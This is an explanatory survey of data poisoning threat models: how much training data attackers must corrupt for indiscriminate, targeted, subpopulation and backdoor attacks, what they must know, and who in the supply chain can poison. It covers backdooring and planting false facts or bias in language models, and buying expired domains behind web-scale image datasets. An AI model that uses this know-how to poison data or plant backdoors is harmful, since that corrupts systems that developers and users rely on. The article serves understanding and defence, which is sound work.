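# Data poisoning threat models: how much training data an attacker must corrupt, and what the attacker must know

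## What data poisoning is and what a threat model specifies

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. An attacker adds, alters or removes some of that data before training so that the trained system makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Researchers have studied such attacks on spam filters, image classifiers, recommendation systems and language models. Much of their work is about how much of the data an attacker must control, and how much the attacker must know, for the attack to work.

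A training set is a collection of examples, called records. For a spam filter, each record is an email labeled "spam" or "legitimate". A learner is the procedure that produces a model from the training set. In this example, the model is the finished filter, which takes a new email and returns a label. In a neural network, the model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which the learner adjusts until the outputs fit the training records. A record is poisoned if the attacker has added or altered it, and clean otherwise.

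A 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores emails by the words in them, is a simple example of data poisoning. The poisoned training emails were labelled as spam but also contained many words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on them began to score ordinary mail as spam. The attacker changed neither the filter's code nor the legitimate emails that went missing. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that attackers can do this because people who build datasets collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Ordinary computer security, by contrast, keeps outsiders out with firewalls and passwords.

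### Random errors, altered inputs and tampered weights

Training sets contain wrong labels even when nobody is attacking, because people make mistakes. Theorists often assume that each label flips independently with some fixed probability. Such errors do surprisingly little harm. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) gave an efficient algorithm for an important class of logical rules that finds the right rule at any error rate below one half. Random errors don't consistently support any particular wrong rule, so with enough records the correct labels outweigh them.

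Unlike random errors, an attacker's errors can all push the learner in the same direction. In the malicious noise model, an adversary can write anything into a random share of the records. Once that share reaches e/(1 + e), no learner can guarantee an error rate of e, however much data it has. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* cites this limit as well known. For a target of 10% error, the limit is about 9% of the records. By contrast, Angluin and Laird's algorithm tolerates 40% of labels being flipped at random. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the adversary can forge whole records and random noise here changes only labels, but the gap is large enough to show why one can infer little about poisoned data from results about noisy data.

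In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training set alone and alters an input to the model after training. The standard example is a stop sign with small changes that make an image classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later activates it by adding a chosen feature, the trigger, to an input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data.

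Prompt injection is an attack on language models in use. These models receive instructions and data as a single stream of text, so an attacker who can add text to the stream can add instructions. The attack does not change the model's weights. A doctored web page can be used for prompt injection if an assistant fetches it while answering a question, or for data poisoning if a developer's crawler collects it for the next training run. The effect of poisoning can stay in the weights long after the page has disappeared.

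An attacker can also change a model's weights directly, for instance by offering a doctored model for download. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model by sending updates to a central server, an attacker can send false updates. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and count it as a branch of poisoning alongside data poisoning. Questions of quantity need to treat the two separately, because an attacker who can change the weights directly is not limited by the number of records they can corrupt. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, describe an intermediate case in which a customer with little computing power hands all of its training to an untrusted firm. The firm can then tamper with both the data and the training procedure, and the customer's main check is to measure the returned model's accuracy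 on held-back data.

### The formal setting

The attacker turns a clean training set D of N records into an altered set D′, and the learner trains on D′ with nothing to mark which records changed. The size of the attack is the number of insertions plus removals needed to get from D to D′. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) and *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) both use this measure, which is called the symmetric difference. Replacing a record counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion. Changing only a record's label also counts as two, because the relabelled record is treated as a different record.

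This way of counting can double the attack size. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. An attacker who wants 1% of the final set to be poisoned can overwrite 600 images or add 606 new ones. The attack size is 1,200 in the first case, because each overwritten image counts twice, and 606 in the second. The poisoning rate, meaning poisoned records as a share of the whole training set, is 1% in both. When the attacker can change only labels, some authors, including Levine and Feizi, count each change once. Anyone comparing a percentage from one paper with a count from another has to check how each was calculated.

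The learner can be written as a function A from training sets to models, so that A(D′) is the model the victim ends up with. Let G be a score that rises as the model behaves more in the way the attacker wants, and let b be the attacker's budget. The attacker's problem is then:

choose D′ to maximise G(A(D′)), with the attack size from D to D′ at most b.

The attacker's problem is hard because training, A, is itself an optimisation, a search for the weights that best fit the data. To score a candidate D′, the attacker has to train a model on it, or predict what training would do, then change D′ and repeat the process. Researchers call this search within a search a bilevel problem. For simple models the inner search has an exact solution, which early attacks relied on. For neural networks nobody can compute an exact one, so attacks approximate it. Goldblum and colleagues describe one method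 that simulates only several steps of training, and a later one that simulates realistic training on an ensemble of models but needs many graphics processors to run efficiently. Even choosing the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, according to Cinà and colleagues, which means that no known method solves large cases in reasonable time.

If an attack with 500 poisoned records succeeds, then 500 is enough under the conditions tested. If it fails, the approximate search may have missed a set of 500 records that would have succeeded. Only a proof can establish that no D′ within the budget would have worked.

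### One forged value in a hundred

A learner can be as simple as an average. Suppose the training set has 99 honest readings of 50, and the attacker adds one forged reading of 5,000. If the learner takes the mean, its answer rises from 50 to (99 × 50 + 5,000) / 100 = 99.5, but if it takes the median, the middle value of the sorted readings, its answer stays at 50.

The attacker, the budget and the forged record are the same in both cases, so the damage depends on the learner as well as the budget.

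If a system takes the mean of 99 honest readings of 50 and one forged reading, the attacker can produce any answer by choosing the forged value. A forged reading of 95,050, for example, makes the mean exactly 1,000. If the system uses the median instead, 98 forged readings of 5,000 still leave the answer at 50, and the attacker needs 100 to bring it to 5,000. (If the honest readings varied, each forgery could move the median to a neighbouring reading, which is usually a small step.) The defender can also keep the mean but reject every reading above 100, so that one forged high value can raise the mean to at most 50.5.

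### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model states what a security claim assumes about the attacker and the defender. For data poisoning it needs five parts:

1. Goal: what the attacker wants from the trained model. This may be lower accuracy in general (an indiscriminate attack), a wrong output on particular inputs (a targeted attack) or a behaviour that appears only with a trigger (a backdoor).
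2. Access: which records the attacker can reach, and what the attacker can do to them. Some attackers can add records but delete none. Some can change labels and nothing else, and others can change content while somebody else assigns the labels.
3. Budget: how much the attacker may change, and in what unit. It may be a number of records, a share of the data, or the total size of the alterations, such as the summed change in pixel values over all the images.
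4. Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the training data, the learner and the inputs the model will later meet. A white-box attacker knows the model, the training method and the data, and a black-box attacker knows none of them.
5. The defender's response: which learner the defender uses, whether anyone filters the data or inspects the model, and whether the attacker knows about these measures when choosing D′.

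Papers divide threat models into different parts. Cinà and colleagues describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability (which includes access and budget), and describe the defender by the same three. A defender may or may not have the training data, a separate set of data known to be clean, control over training, and access to the model's weights. Cinà and colleagues also found that some attacks work as expected only if the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong, an assumption that earlier papers had not stated.

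The claim that "1% of the data is enough" is false on MNIST if the attacker wants to corrupt most predictions but can change only labels, and the defender uses a learner built by Levine and Feizi. The learner trains many models, each with the labels from a separate slice of the data, and lets them vote. Levine and Feizi proved that for at least half of the test images, an attacker who changes 600 labels (1.0%) cannot alter the result of the vote, whatever the attacker knows. Without an attack, the learner still classifies more than 93% of test images correctly.

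The conclusion no longer follows if the attacker wants one particular image misread, because that image may be outside the protected half, where the proof does not show that 600 labels are too few. If the attacker can insert whole images, Levine and Feizi need another version of their method, which protects half of the test images against a little over 500 insertions, roughly 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs, that version protects half of the test images against nine insertions, about 0.02%, though a tenth would not necessarily succeed. An ordinary neural network used in place of the vote has no guarantee of this kind.

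A claim about how much data an attacker must poison is also incomplete if it omits the budget's unit or the attacker's knowledge. One per cent of the documents in a text collection could contain 0.1% of the words or 10% of them. And if the attacker needed a full copy of the training set to design the poisoned records, the 1% figure leaves out the harder part of the attack, which is obtaining that copy. Adjectives are unreliable too. In their table of attacks, Cinà and colleagues use "small" for any amount of poisoning up to 10% of the training set.

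### From malicious errors to a standard vocabulary

Theorists studied corrupted training data before security researchers did. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces adversarial models of noise back to the malicious noise that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1988) then studied the worst case, in which an adversary produces the errors in order to defeat the learner. They were motivated partly by hardware faults, which may be rare but can corrupt data unpredictably. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. The SpamBayes attack followed two years later. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues used the nested optimisation against support vector machines, a then widely used type of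 classifier, and in 2017 Gu and colleagues planted the first backdoor in an image classifier.

Poisoning attacks have also occurred outside the laboratory, though their history is short. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours, after users had taught it offensive statements. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues say the attackers relied on the fact that both systems kept learning from new material after their release. They consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it takes some control over training, but they also report that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The difficulty in practice therefore depends a good deal on where the training data comes from.

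NIST's 2025 taxonomy is the closest thing the field has to a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. These criteria only partly match the five parts of a poisoning threat model. The taxonomy includes the stage because it covers every sort of attack on machine learning. It lists defences separately, as mitigations for each class of attack, and does not classify attacks by how much data the attacker controls. It divides poisoning attacks mainly by goal. "Availability poisoning" is its term for indiscriminate attacks, while "targeted poisoning" and "backdoor poisoning" have their usual meanings.

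## What the attacker wants the trained model to do

A poisoning goal divides the inputs that a model will meet after training into two groups. On one group the attacker wants the outputs to change. On the other the attacker wants the model to go on working normally, usually so that nobody notices the attack. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measure the effect on each group separately. Let F be a filter that equals 1 for inputs the attacker wants to affect and 0 for all others. As before, A(D) is the model from clean data and A(D′) the model from poisoned data. Then:

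target damage = (error rate of A(D′) where F = 1) − (error rate of A(D) where F = 1)

Collateral damage is the same difference where F = 0. If a clean model misreads 5% of the inputs an attacker cares about and the poisoned model misreads 45%, the target damage is 40 percentage points. Each of the main goals has its own choice of inputs and its own measure of success:

- An indiscriminate attack aims at all the inputs the model ordinarily meets, so there is no second group to protect. Researchers measure the rise in test error.
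- A targeted attack aims at particular inputs, often a single image, which the attacker picks before training and does not alter afterwards. The measure is the share of attempts in which a freshly trained model gives the chosen input the attacker's label.
- A backdoor attack aims at any input to which somebody adds the trigger. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's output, and researchers report it beside the accuracy on inputs without the trigger.
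- A subpopulation attack aims at a kind of input, such as one type of street sign. The measures are target damage on members of the group that the attacker has never seen, and collateral damage on everything else.

The subpopulation attack lies between the targeted attack, where the filter picks out one input, and the indiscriminate attack, where it picks out every input.

Papers also define success differently. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an indiscriminate attack effective if the error rate rises by more than the poisoning rate, so 3% poisoning must lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) counts a subpopulation attack as successful once the model misclassifies half the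 group. Rose and colleagues first required the model to misclassify the whole group, but then a few unusual members often determined how many records the attack needed.

The names for attacks also vary. *Fragile Giants* (2024) treats backdoors as a prominent example of targeted attacks. Looking at which inputs an attack was meant to affect is safer than relying on its name.

### Why the goal sets the size of the budget

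The number of records an attacker must add depends on the goal, as a toy learner shows. Suppose 10,000 clean records fall into 100 groups of 100, and the learner gives every input in a group the label that most of that group's records carry. To change the answer for one group, an attacker has to add 101 records with the wrong label.

An indiscriminate attacker who wants half of all predictions to be wrong must do this in 50 groups, which takes 5,050 records, a third of the enlarged training set. A subpopulation attacker who cares about one group needs 101 records, or 1%. A targeted attacker needs only four poisoned records if the chosen input belongs to an extra group with three clean ones. A backdoor attacker needs only one if no clean record contains the trigger and the learner treats inputs with the trigger as a separate group, because that group then has no clean records.

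Jagielski and colleagues prove a more general version of the subpopulation case. If n records fall into k groups, the smallest group holds at most n/k of them. If an attacker adds that many records with the opposite label, the learner cannot reliably tell which half is genuine. An attack of at most n/k records therefore succeeds more often than not against any learner that decides group by group. More varied data has more groups, so the attack can be smaller.

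Real learners differ from the toy example in ways that change how many records an attacker must corrupt. A linear classifier draws one flat boundary through the whole input space, so a single extreme record can change predictions far from itself, and indiscriminate attacks need fewer poisoned records than the toy example suggests. A backdoor in a neural network takes more than one record, because the network must learn from the poisoned records that the trigger matters more than everything else in the image. It doesn't start with triggered inputs in a separate group, as the toy example does.

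### Lowering accuracy everywhere

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) is the classic demonstration of what one extreme record can do. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attacker knew all 100 images, added one more, chose its label, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the error on a separate set of 500 images. In the runs they present, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A randomly chosen image with a flipped label did much less harm.

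In these example runs, accuracy fell by more than ten points when about 1% of the records were poisoned. But results varied widely when Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random training sets, so these runs alone don't refute the idea that indiscriminate attacks require poisoning much of the training data.

Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for relying on very small samples. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on seven benchmark datasets, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones and assuming an attacker who knew everything about the data and the learner. The best attack raised a support vector machine's error by only 2.4 points when the task was to tell the digit 7 from the digit 1, but by 31.9 points on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email.

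| Dataset | Error without attack (%) | Rise at 3% poisoning (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
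| Enron (email) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns explain the results. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured along the direction the classifier uses to tell them apart. Spread is how widely each class scatters along that direction, and the attacker's range is how far apart two permitted records can be along it. Pixel values, for example, have a fixed minimum and maximum, so an attacker can't submit an arbitrarily bright image.

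These quantities enter through a limit that Suya and colleagues prove on the damage from the best possible attack:

error after attack ≤ clean loss + ε × (largest loss from one permitted record)

Here ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. The loss is a penalty that grows the further a record lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The first term is small if the classes are far apart and tightly packed. The second term is also small if the attacker's range is narrow, because no single record can have much influence.

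They also solved a simple case exactly, with one measurement per record and two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread. The best attack puts all its poisoned records at the two extremes of the permitted range. If those records have enough influence to reverse the classifier's direction, a model with 1% error becomes a model with 99% error. Otherwise, they only shift the boundary, which does little harm when few clean records lie near it.

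Low error before an attack is a poor guide to safety. The trimmed version of Enron had the lowest clean error of the seven and the largest rise in error under attack. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, though Suya and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation across benchmarks, not a cause. Their proofs also cover only linear models. Within those limits, the finding explains how an indiscriminate attacker can "outweigh" clean data without outnumbering it. Each poisoned record can influence the model far more on Enron than on the digits.

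### Changing the answer for one image

Targeted attacks on large neural networks came later. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make networks trained from scratch misclassify one chosen photograph. Their attacker can only make slight changes to training images that keep their correct labels, a restriction known as clean-label poisoning, and so cannot add the chosen photograph to the training set with the wrong label.

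Each training step uses the gradient to move the network's weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the current records. Geiping and colleagues altered their poisoned images so that the resulting steps pointed roughly the same way as the step that the mislabelled photograph would have caused. The network then learns the wrong answer for that photograph without ever seeing it in training.

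For each setting, they drew ten target images at random and trained eight new networks per target. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target the exact label the attacker wanted. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they altered 0.05% of the images, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, then gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time.

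An estimate from ten targets is rough, and harder tests gave lower success rates. On a public benchmark of 100 fixed cases, where the attacker could alter 1% of CIFAR-10, the basic attack succeeded 45% of the time on the type of network used to design it and 8% of the time on another type, VGG11. In five runs against Google's commercial AutoML service, all with the same target, the attacker's label was the model's top prediction once and among its top five every time.

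Jagielski and colleagues later gave the same attack 30 targets at once, again poisoning 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. When they drew the targets at random from one class, the model's prediction changed for only 7.2% of them on average. The figure rose to 13.4% when the targets came from a cluster of similar images. Geiping and colleagues had reached about 90% with a single target, using the same budget and the same limit on pixel changes. Attacking more targets evidently requires more poisoned images, though fewer when the targets are similar than when they are unrelated.

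### Why some groups are easier to attack than others

Jagielski and colleagues attacked a group much as in the toy example, by adding records that resembled the group's members but carried a wrong label. They scaled the number of poisoned records to the size of the group, usually adding between half and twice the number of members.

Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters and attacked each cluster by adding one poisoned record per member. In the five most affected clusters, a large network's error rate rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points. Each attack added about 180 records to a training set of 25,000. Accuracy on all other images fell by only 1.3 percentage points. In a smaller network, the error rate on the targeted clusters rose about half as much. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more group-specific boundaries, which would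 make them more like the toy learner.

Those five clusters were the worst of the hundred, so their average is a poor guide to the effect on a group an attacker might care about. Film reviews were harder to attack. With one poisoned record per member, the five worst-hit groups of reviews lost 12.9 points on average. Even with two poisoned records per member, no group in any experiment fell to zero accuracy.

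To explain the variation, Rose and colleagues define the difficulty of an attack as the smallest number of poisoned records that succeeds, divided by the number of clean records. They estimate the smallest number from the best attack they can find. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the interactive article that accompanies their work, covers 4,338 groups from the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each group contains people who earn less and share up to three attributes, and the attacker wants the model to predict that they earn more.

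For 1,602 of the groups, the clean model was already wrong often enough to meet the attacker's goal. The number of poisoned records needed to attack the other 2,736 varied widely. Attacking people who had never married took 1,490, while attacking divorced craft-repair workers took 281. The clean model classified both groups perfectly, so you can't tell from its accuracy on a group how easily that group can be attacked.

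A group's location in the data explains a good part of the difference. In two-dimensional test data, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack because the decision boundary could bend around them without affecting many other records. Attacking a group in the middle of a cluster took more than 800 poisoned records. Any boundary that misclassified this group also misclassified many of its neighbours, whose clean records pulled the boundary back.

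The best single predictor of how much poisoned data an attack needs was the difference in loss on the clean data between the clean model and the model the attacker wants. An attack needs little poisoned data if the attacker's model fits the clean data almost as well as the clean model does. Neighbours that already have the attacker's label also help, since they reduce this difference. But the amount needed still varied a good deal between groups of similar size, with similar neighbours and perfect clean accuracy, for reasons the article could not identify. This work all used linear support vector machines, and it remains unclear how far the details apply to neural networks.

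### Planting a trigger

Many papers in 2017 assumed that a poisoner controlled about 20% of the training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few dozen records could be enough. The attacker wanted a face recognition network to identify someone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a chosen person. The network was trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the network nor its training data, and could only add images labeled with the chosen person's name.

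With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with medium-sized glasses. A match counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as without poisoning. The network was also tested with other glasses, to see whether it had learned to react to glasses in general, and none of them set off the backdoor.

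Fifty-seven poisoned images out of 600,000 is about 0.01%, but Chen and colleagues drew only 115,470 images per round of training, to balance the classes. The budgets they tested are almost exactly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that number. If all 57 poisoned images appeared in every round, they made up 0.05% of the images in each round, five times their share of the full collection. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the later statement by Jagielski and colleagues that backdoor attackers need a relatively large fraction of the data, such as 10% or 20%.

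With few poisoned images, success depended on the choice of trigger. When the attacker made the glasses faint in the training images to hide them from human checkers, 57 poisoned images still gave a success rate over 90% for purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% for large black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. More people in the clean images may also have worn dark frames, which would have given the network correct examples to counter the poisoned ones. With 577 poisoned images, every trigger passed 90%.

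Chen and colleagues' most quoted number, five poisoned records, comes from a different experiment. The attacker used a photograph of one person as the "key" and added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data under someone else's name. In all ten repetitions, the network then misidentified both the photograph and new noisy copies of it. Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it better fits the definition of a targeted attack, because the attacker adds no trigger to the photograph and only wants that face misidentified. Geiping and colleagues needed more than 500 images to do something similar on ImageNet. The datasets differ, and Geiping's attacker also had to leave every label correct, so it could not add mislabeled near-copies of the target as Chen's did.

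### Triggers that occur naturally

A poisoned translation model might mistranslate every sentence that contains a particular ordinary word. This meets the broad definition of a backdoor, because the behaviour depends on a chosen feature of the input. But nobody has to insert this trigger, because people already use the word in their own sentences. Jagielski and colleagues class an attack of this kind as a subpopulation attack, where the subpopulation is sentences containing the word.

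That description is better when the attacker wants ordinary users to get wrong translations, and the right measure is then the error rate on natural sentences containing the word. If the attacker or an accomplice plans to insert the word into chosen sentences later, the attack is a backdoor, and the right measure is its success rate on sentences with the word inserted. The same poisoned model could serve both purposes.

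The natural trigger also changes how many records the attacker must corrupt. If one sentence in a thousand contains the word, a million clean records include about a thousand correct examples that the attacker has to overcome, whereas an invented word would appear in none. The defender is also more likely to discover the attack, because some of the test sentences will contain the word. The effect may still be hard to notice, since if the attack made the model get all of those sentences wrong and affected no others, overall accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

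### A false fact in a language model

An attacker might want a language model to give the wrong capital for a country, however people ask. The attacker can't list every wording beforehand, and some requests, such as those for a travel plan or a quiz, involve the capital only indirectly. Because the attacker wants to affect all of these requests and leave the model's other answers alone, this is a subpopulation attack. It would be a targeted attack if the attacker cared about only one exact wording of one question. The country's name is not a trigger, because the attacker still wants the model to answer questions about the country's rivers correctly.

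The attacker wants the model to state one particular falsehood, so target damage should be measured as the share of new, differently worded questions the model answers with that falsehood, minus the same share for a clean model. The usual measure, error rate, would also count any other wrong capital, or a refusal to answer, as a success.

Collateral damage is harder to define because facts are connected. If the model's output also places the country's parliament in the false capital, the attacker may welcome the consistency, but a tester checking facts about parliaments will count it as an unrelated error. Anyone measuring such an attack has to decide in advance which related answers are part of the target.

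By the same reasoning as for images, the budget should depend on how often the true fact appears in the clean data. The capital of France appears in a huge number of documents, while the opening year of a small museum may appear in two or three. An attacker who wants to change the museum's date therefore has far fewer correct documents to outweigh than one who wants to change the capital, even though both attacks have the same kind of goal and the same measure of success.

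## Which records the attacker can change

An attacker may be able to add records to a training set, delete records, change labels, make small changes to inputs, or replace whole records. An attacker who can replace a record can also relabel it or slightly change its input, and one who can both add and delete records can also replace them. But an attacker who can only add records can't remove clean ones, and one who can only change labels can't change the inputs.

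A proof that a model withstands 100 replaced records also covers 100 changed labels, but a proof against 100 added records doesn't cover 100 deletions. Attack results carry over from weaker attackers to stronger ones. If changing 100 labels is enough to corrupt a model, an attacker who can replace 100 records can corrupt it too, but an attacker who can only add records may need more.

The toy learner takes a majority vote in each group. If a group has 60 records with the correct label and 40 with the wrong one, an attacker can change its answer by adding 21 wrongly labelled records, deleting 21 correct ones, or relabelling 11 correct ones. Relabelling needs the fewest changes because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Measured by the symmetric difference, the relabelling attack has a size of 22. If all 100 labels are correct, the attacker needs 101 additions or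 51 relabellings, and deletion can't produce the wrong answer because no record has the wrong label. In both cases, small changes to inputs have no effect unless they move a record into another group.

When the attacker can only make small changes to inputs, the budget includes the size of each change as well as the number of records. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that slightly alters every image in a dataset, a poisoning rate of 100%, so that models trained on it reach low accuracy. A social media company could use this method to stop competitors from training on its users' photographs. For attacks like this, the percentage of records means little without the size of the change, and Cinà and colleagues list the two separately in their table of attacks.

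### Poisoned images with correct labels

An attacker who controls labels can easily make a model misclassify one image by adding copies of it with the wrong label to the training set. But often someone else assigns the labels. A company may have people check each image, or get its labels for suspicious software from an antivirus firm. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's message or label anything, but it can send its own emails to people whose mail goes into the training set.

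Clean-label attacks are possible because a network's internal view of an image differs from a person's. A network turns an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, and its last layer draws a boundary between classes through the space of these lists. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can end up with nearly the same list. Shafahi and colleagues started from an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and altered it slightly so that its list came close to that of a target picture, such as a particular fish. The altered picture is the one that minimises:

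(distance to the target inside the network)² + β × (distance to the original dog in pixels)²

A larger β keeps the picture closer to the original dog. A human checker sees a dog and labels it correctly. When the network retrains, it has to shift its boundary to put the altered dog on the dog side, and the fish right beside it may end up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues needed one poisoned image per attack when they retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a standard image network, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test photographs in turn, and the attack succeeded every time. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

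That result needed favourable conditions. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the altered dog remained next to the fish throughout training. The attacker knew the network and its weights, though not the rest of the training data. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 records to fit, so it could fit every record exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible when people adapt a network in this way. The setup is still plausible, because companies with little data often download a well-known public network and retrain only its last layer. An attacker could therefore guess much of what they use.

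A single poisoned image failed when retraining could change every layer. This test used a smaller network and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a poisoned image that looked like a frog and an aeroplane as the target. Retraining changed the early layers so that the network again grouped the poisoned frog with other frogs, while its representation of the aeroplane stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images, made from many different originals, and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This worked 53% of the time against randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the time against the aeroplanes the network was least sure of. A similar attack on birds, using poisoned images that looked like dogs, succeeded in about 60% of trials.

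Fifty images are still only 0.1% of CIFAR-10. But the label is less clearly clean if people can see the faint copy. Shafahi and colleagues say that people often can't recognise it at 30% opacity but notice it at 50%. The attacked network also started from weights already trained on clean data. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first clean-label success against networks trained from random starting weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) points out that earlier attacks of this type also required the attacker to know the victim's model completely.

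Clean-label results are most relevant to datasets that somebody checks. An attacker has much less reason to keep every label plausible in a dataset of billions of captioned images scraped from the web, because nobody looks at most of the records.

### Who has which powers

What an attacker can change depends largely on their position in the supply chain. The following table shows only the usual pattern, because contracts and software permissions vary.

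| Role | What this attacker can change | What limits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who publishes on the web | Adds material, and edits or removes pages they control | Cost, and whether crawlers and filters keep the material |
| Paid annotator | Changes labels on assigned records | Size of the assignment, and checks against other annotators |
| Data supplier | Adds, withholds, relabels or replaces records in its own delivery | Its share of the data, and the buyer's checks |
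| Insider at the developer | May have every power over the whole dataset | Software permissions, and the risk that colleagues notice |
| Party that trains the model | Changes any record and the training procedure | The finished model must seem useful |

Strangers differ in their access to training data. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish people who put material on the web and wait for a crawler from people who can send records straight to a system, such as users of a chatbot or spam filter. They also describe participants in federated learning, who control the inputs and labels on their own devices but see only a small slice of the data. Annotators who rank a chatbot's answers have power similar to that of annotators who assign labels, because the rankings become training data.

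*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) explains why the last row of the table needs a different budget. An outsider has to get poisoned records past the people building the model, so most earlier research on backdoors assumed a poisoning rate of 5% or less. A malicious model builder doesn't have to hide the records from anyone, so it can poison most or all of the data and release the finished model on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where users know little about its training.

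Das and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations with an attacker of this kind, who wanted a language model to give favourable or hostile answers about a chosen topic. Hostile bias was easier to plant than favourable bias. The two defences they tested could weaken the backdoors, but doing so either greatly reduced the model's general performance or required heavy computation. Anyone downloading a model from an unknown builder therefore can't rely on a defence that researchers have tested only at low poisoning rates.

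Strangers and annotators need to hide, which is a good reason to assume they will corrupt only a small share of the data, but it doesn't justify 5% in particular. In a set of 10,000 examples for adapting a language model, 5% is 500 records, which one determined contributor could write. A corpus for training a language model from scratch may contain a trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and 5% of that is 50 billion. A stranger would probably run out of money or web pages before corrupting that many. A supplier's limit is its share of the data, so a firm that buys a fifth of its records from one company should consider a poisoning rate of up to 20%.

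### What access to web data costs

In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for about $60. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated this price without poisoning anything. Such datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address at the time of download decides which image the user receives, and control over some of the addresses was for sale. The $60 would have covered about 40,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M.

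This attacker can replace an image completely but can't change its caption. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that was enough by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack, and training a model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images were 0.00025% of the dataset, far fewer than an attacker could have bought for $60.

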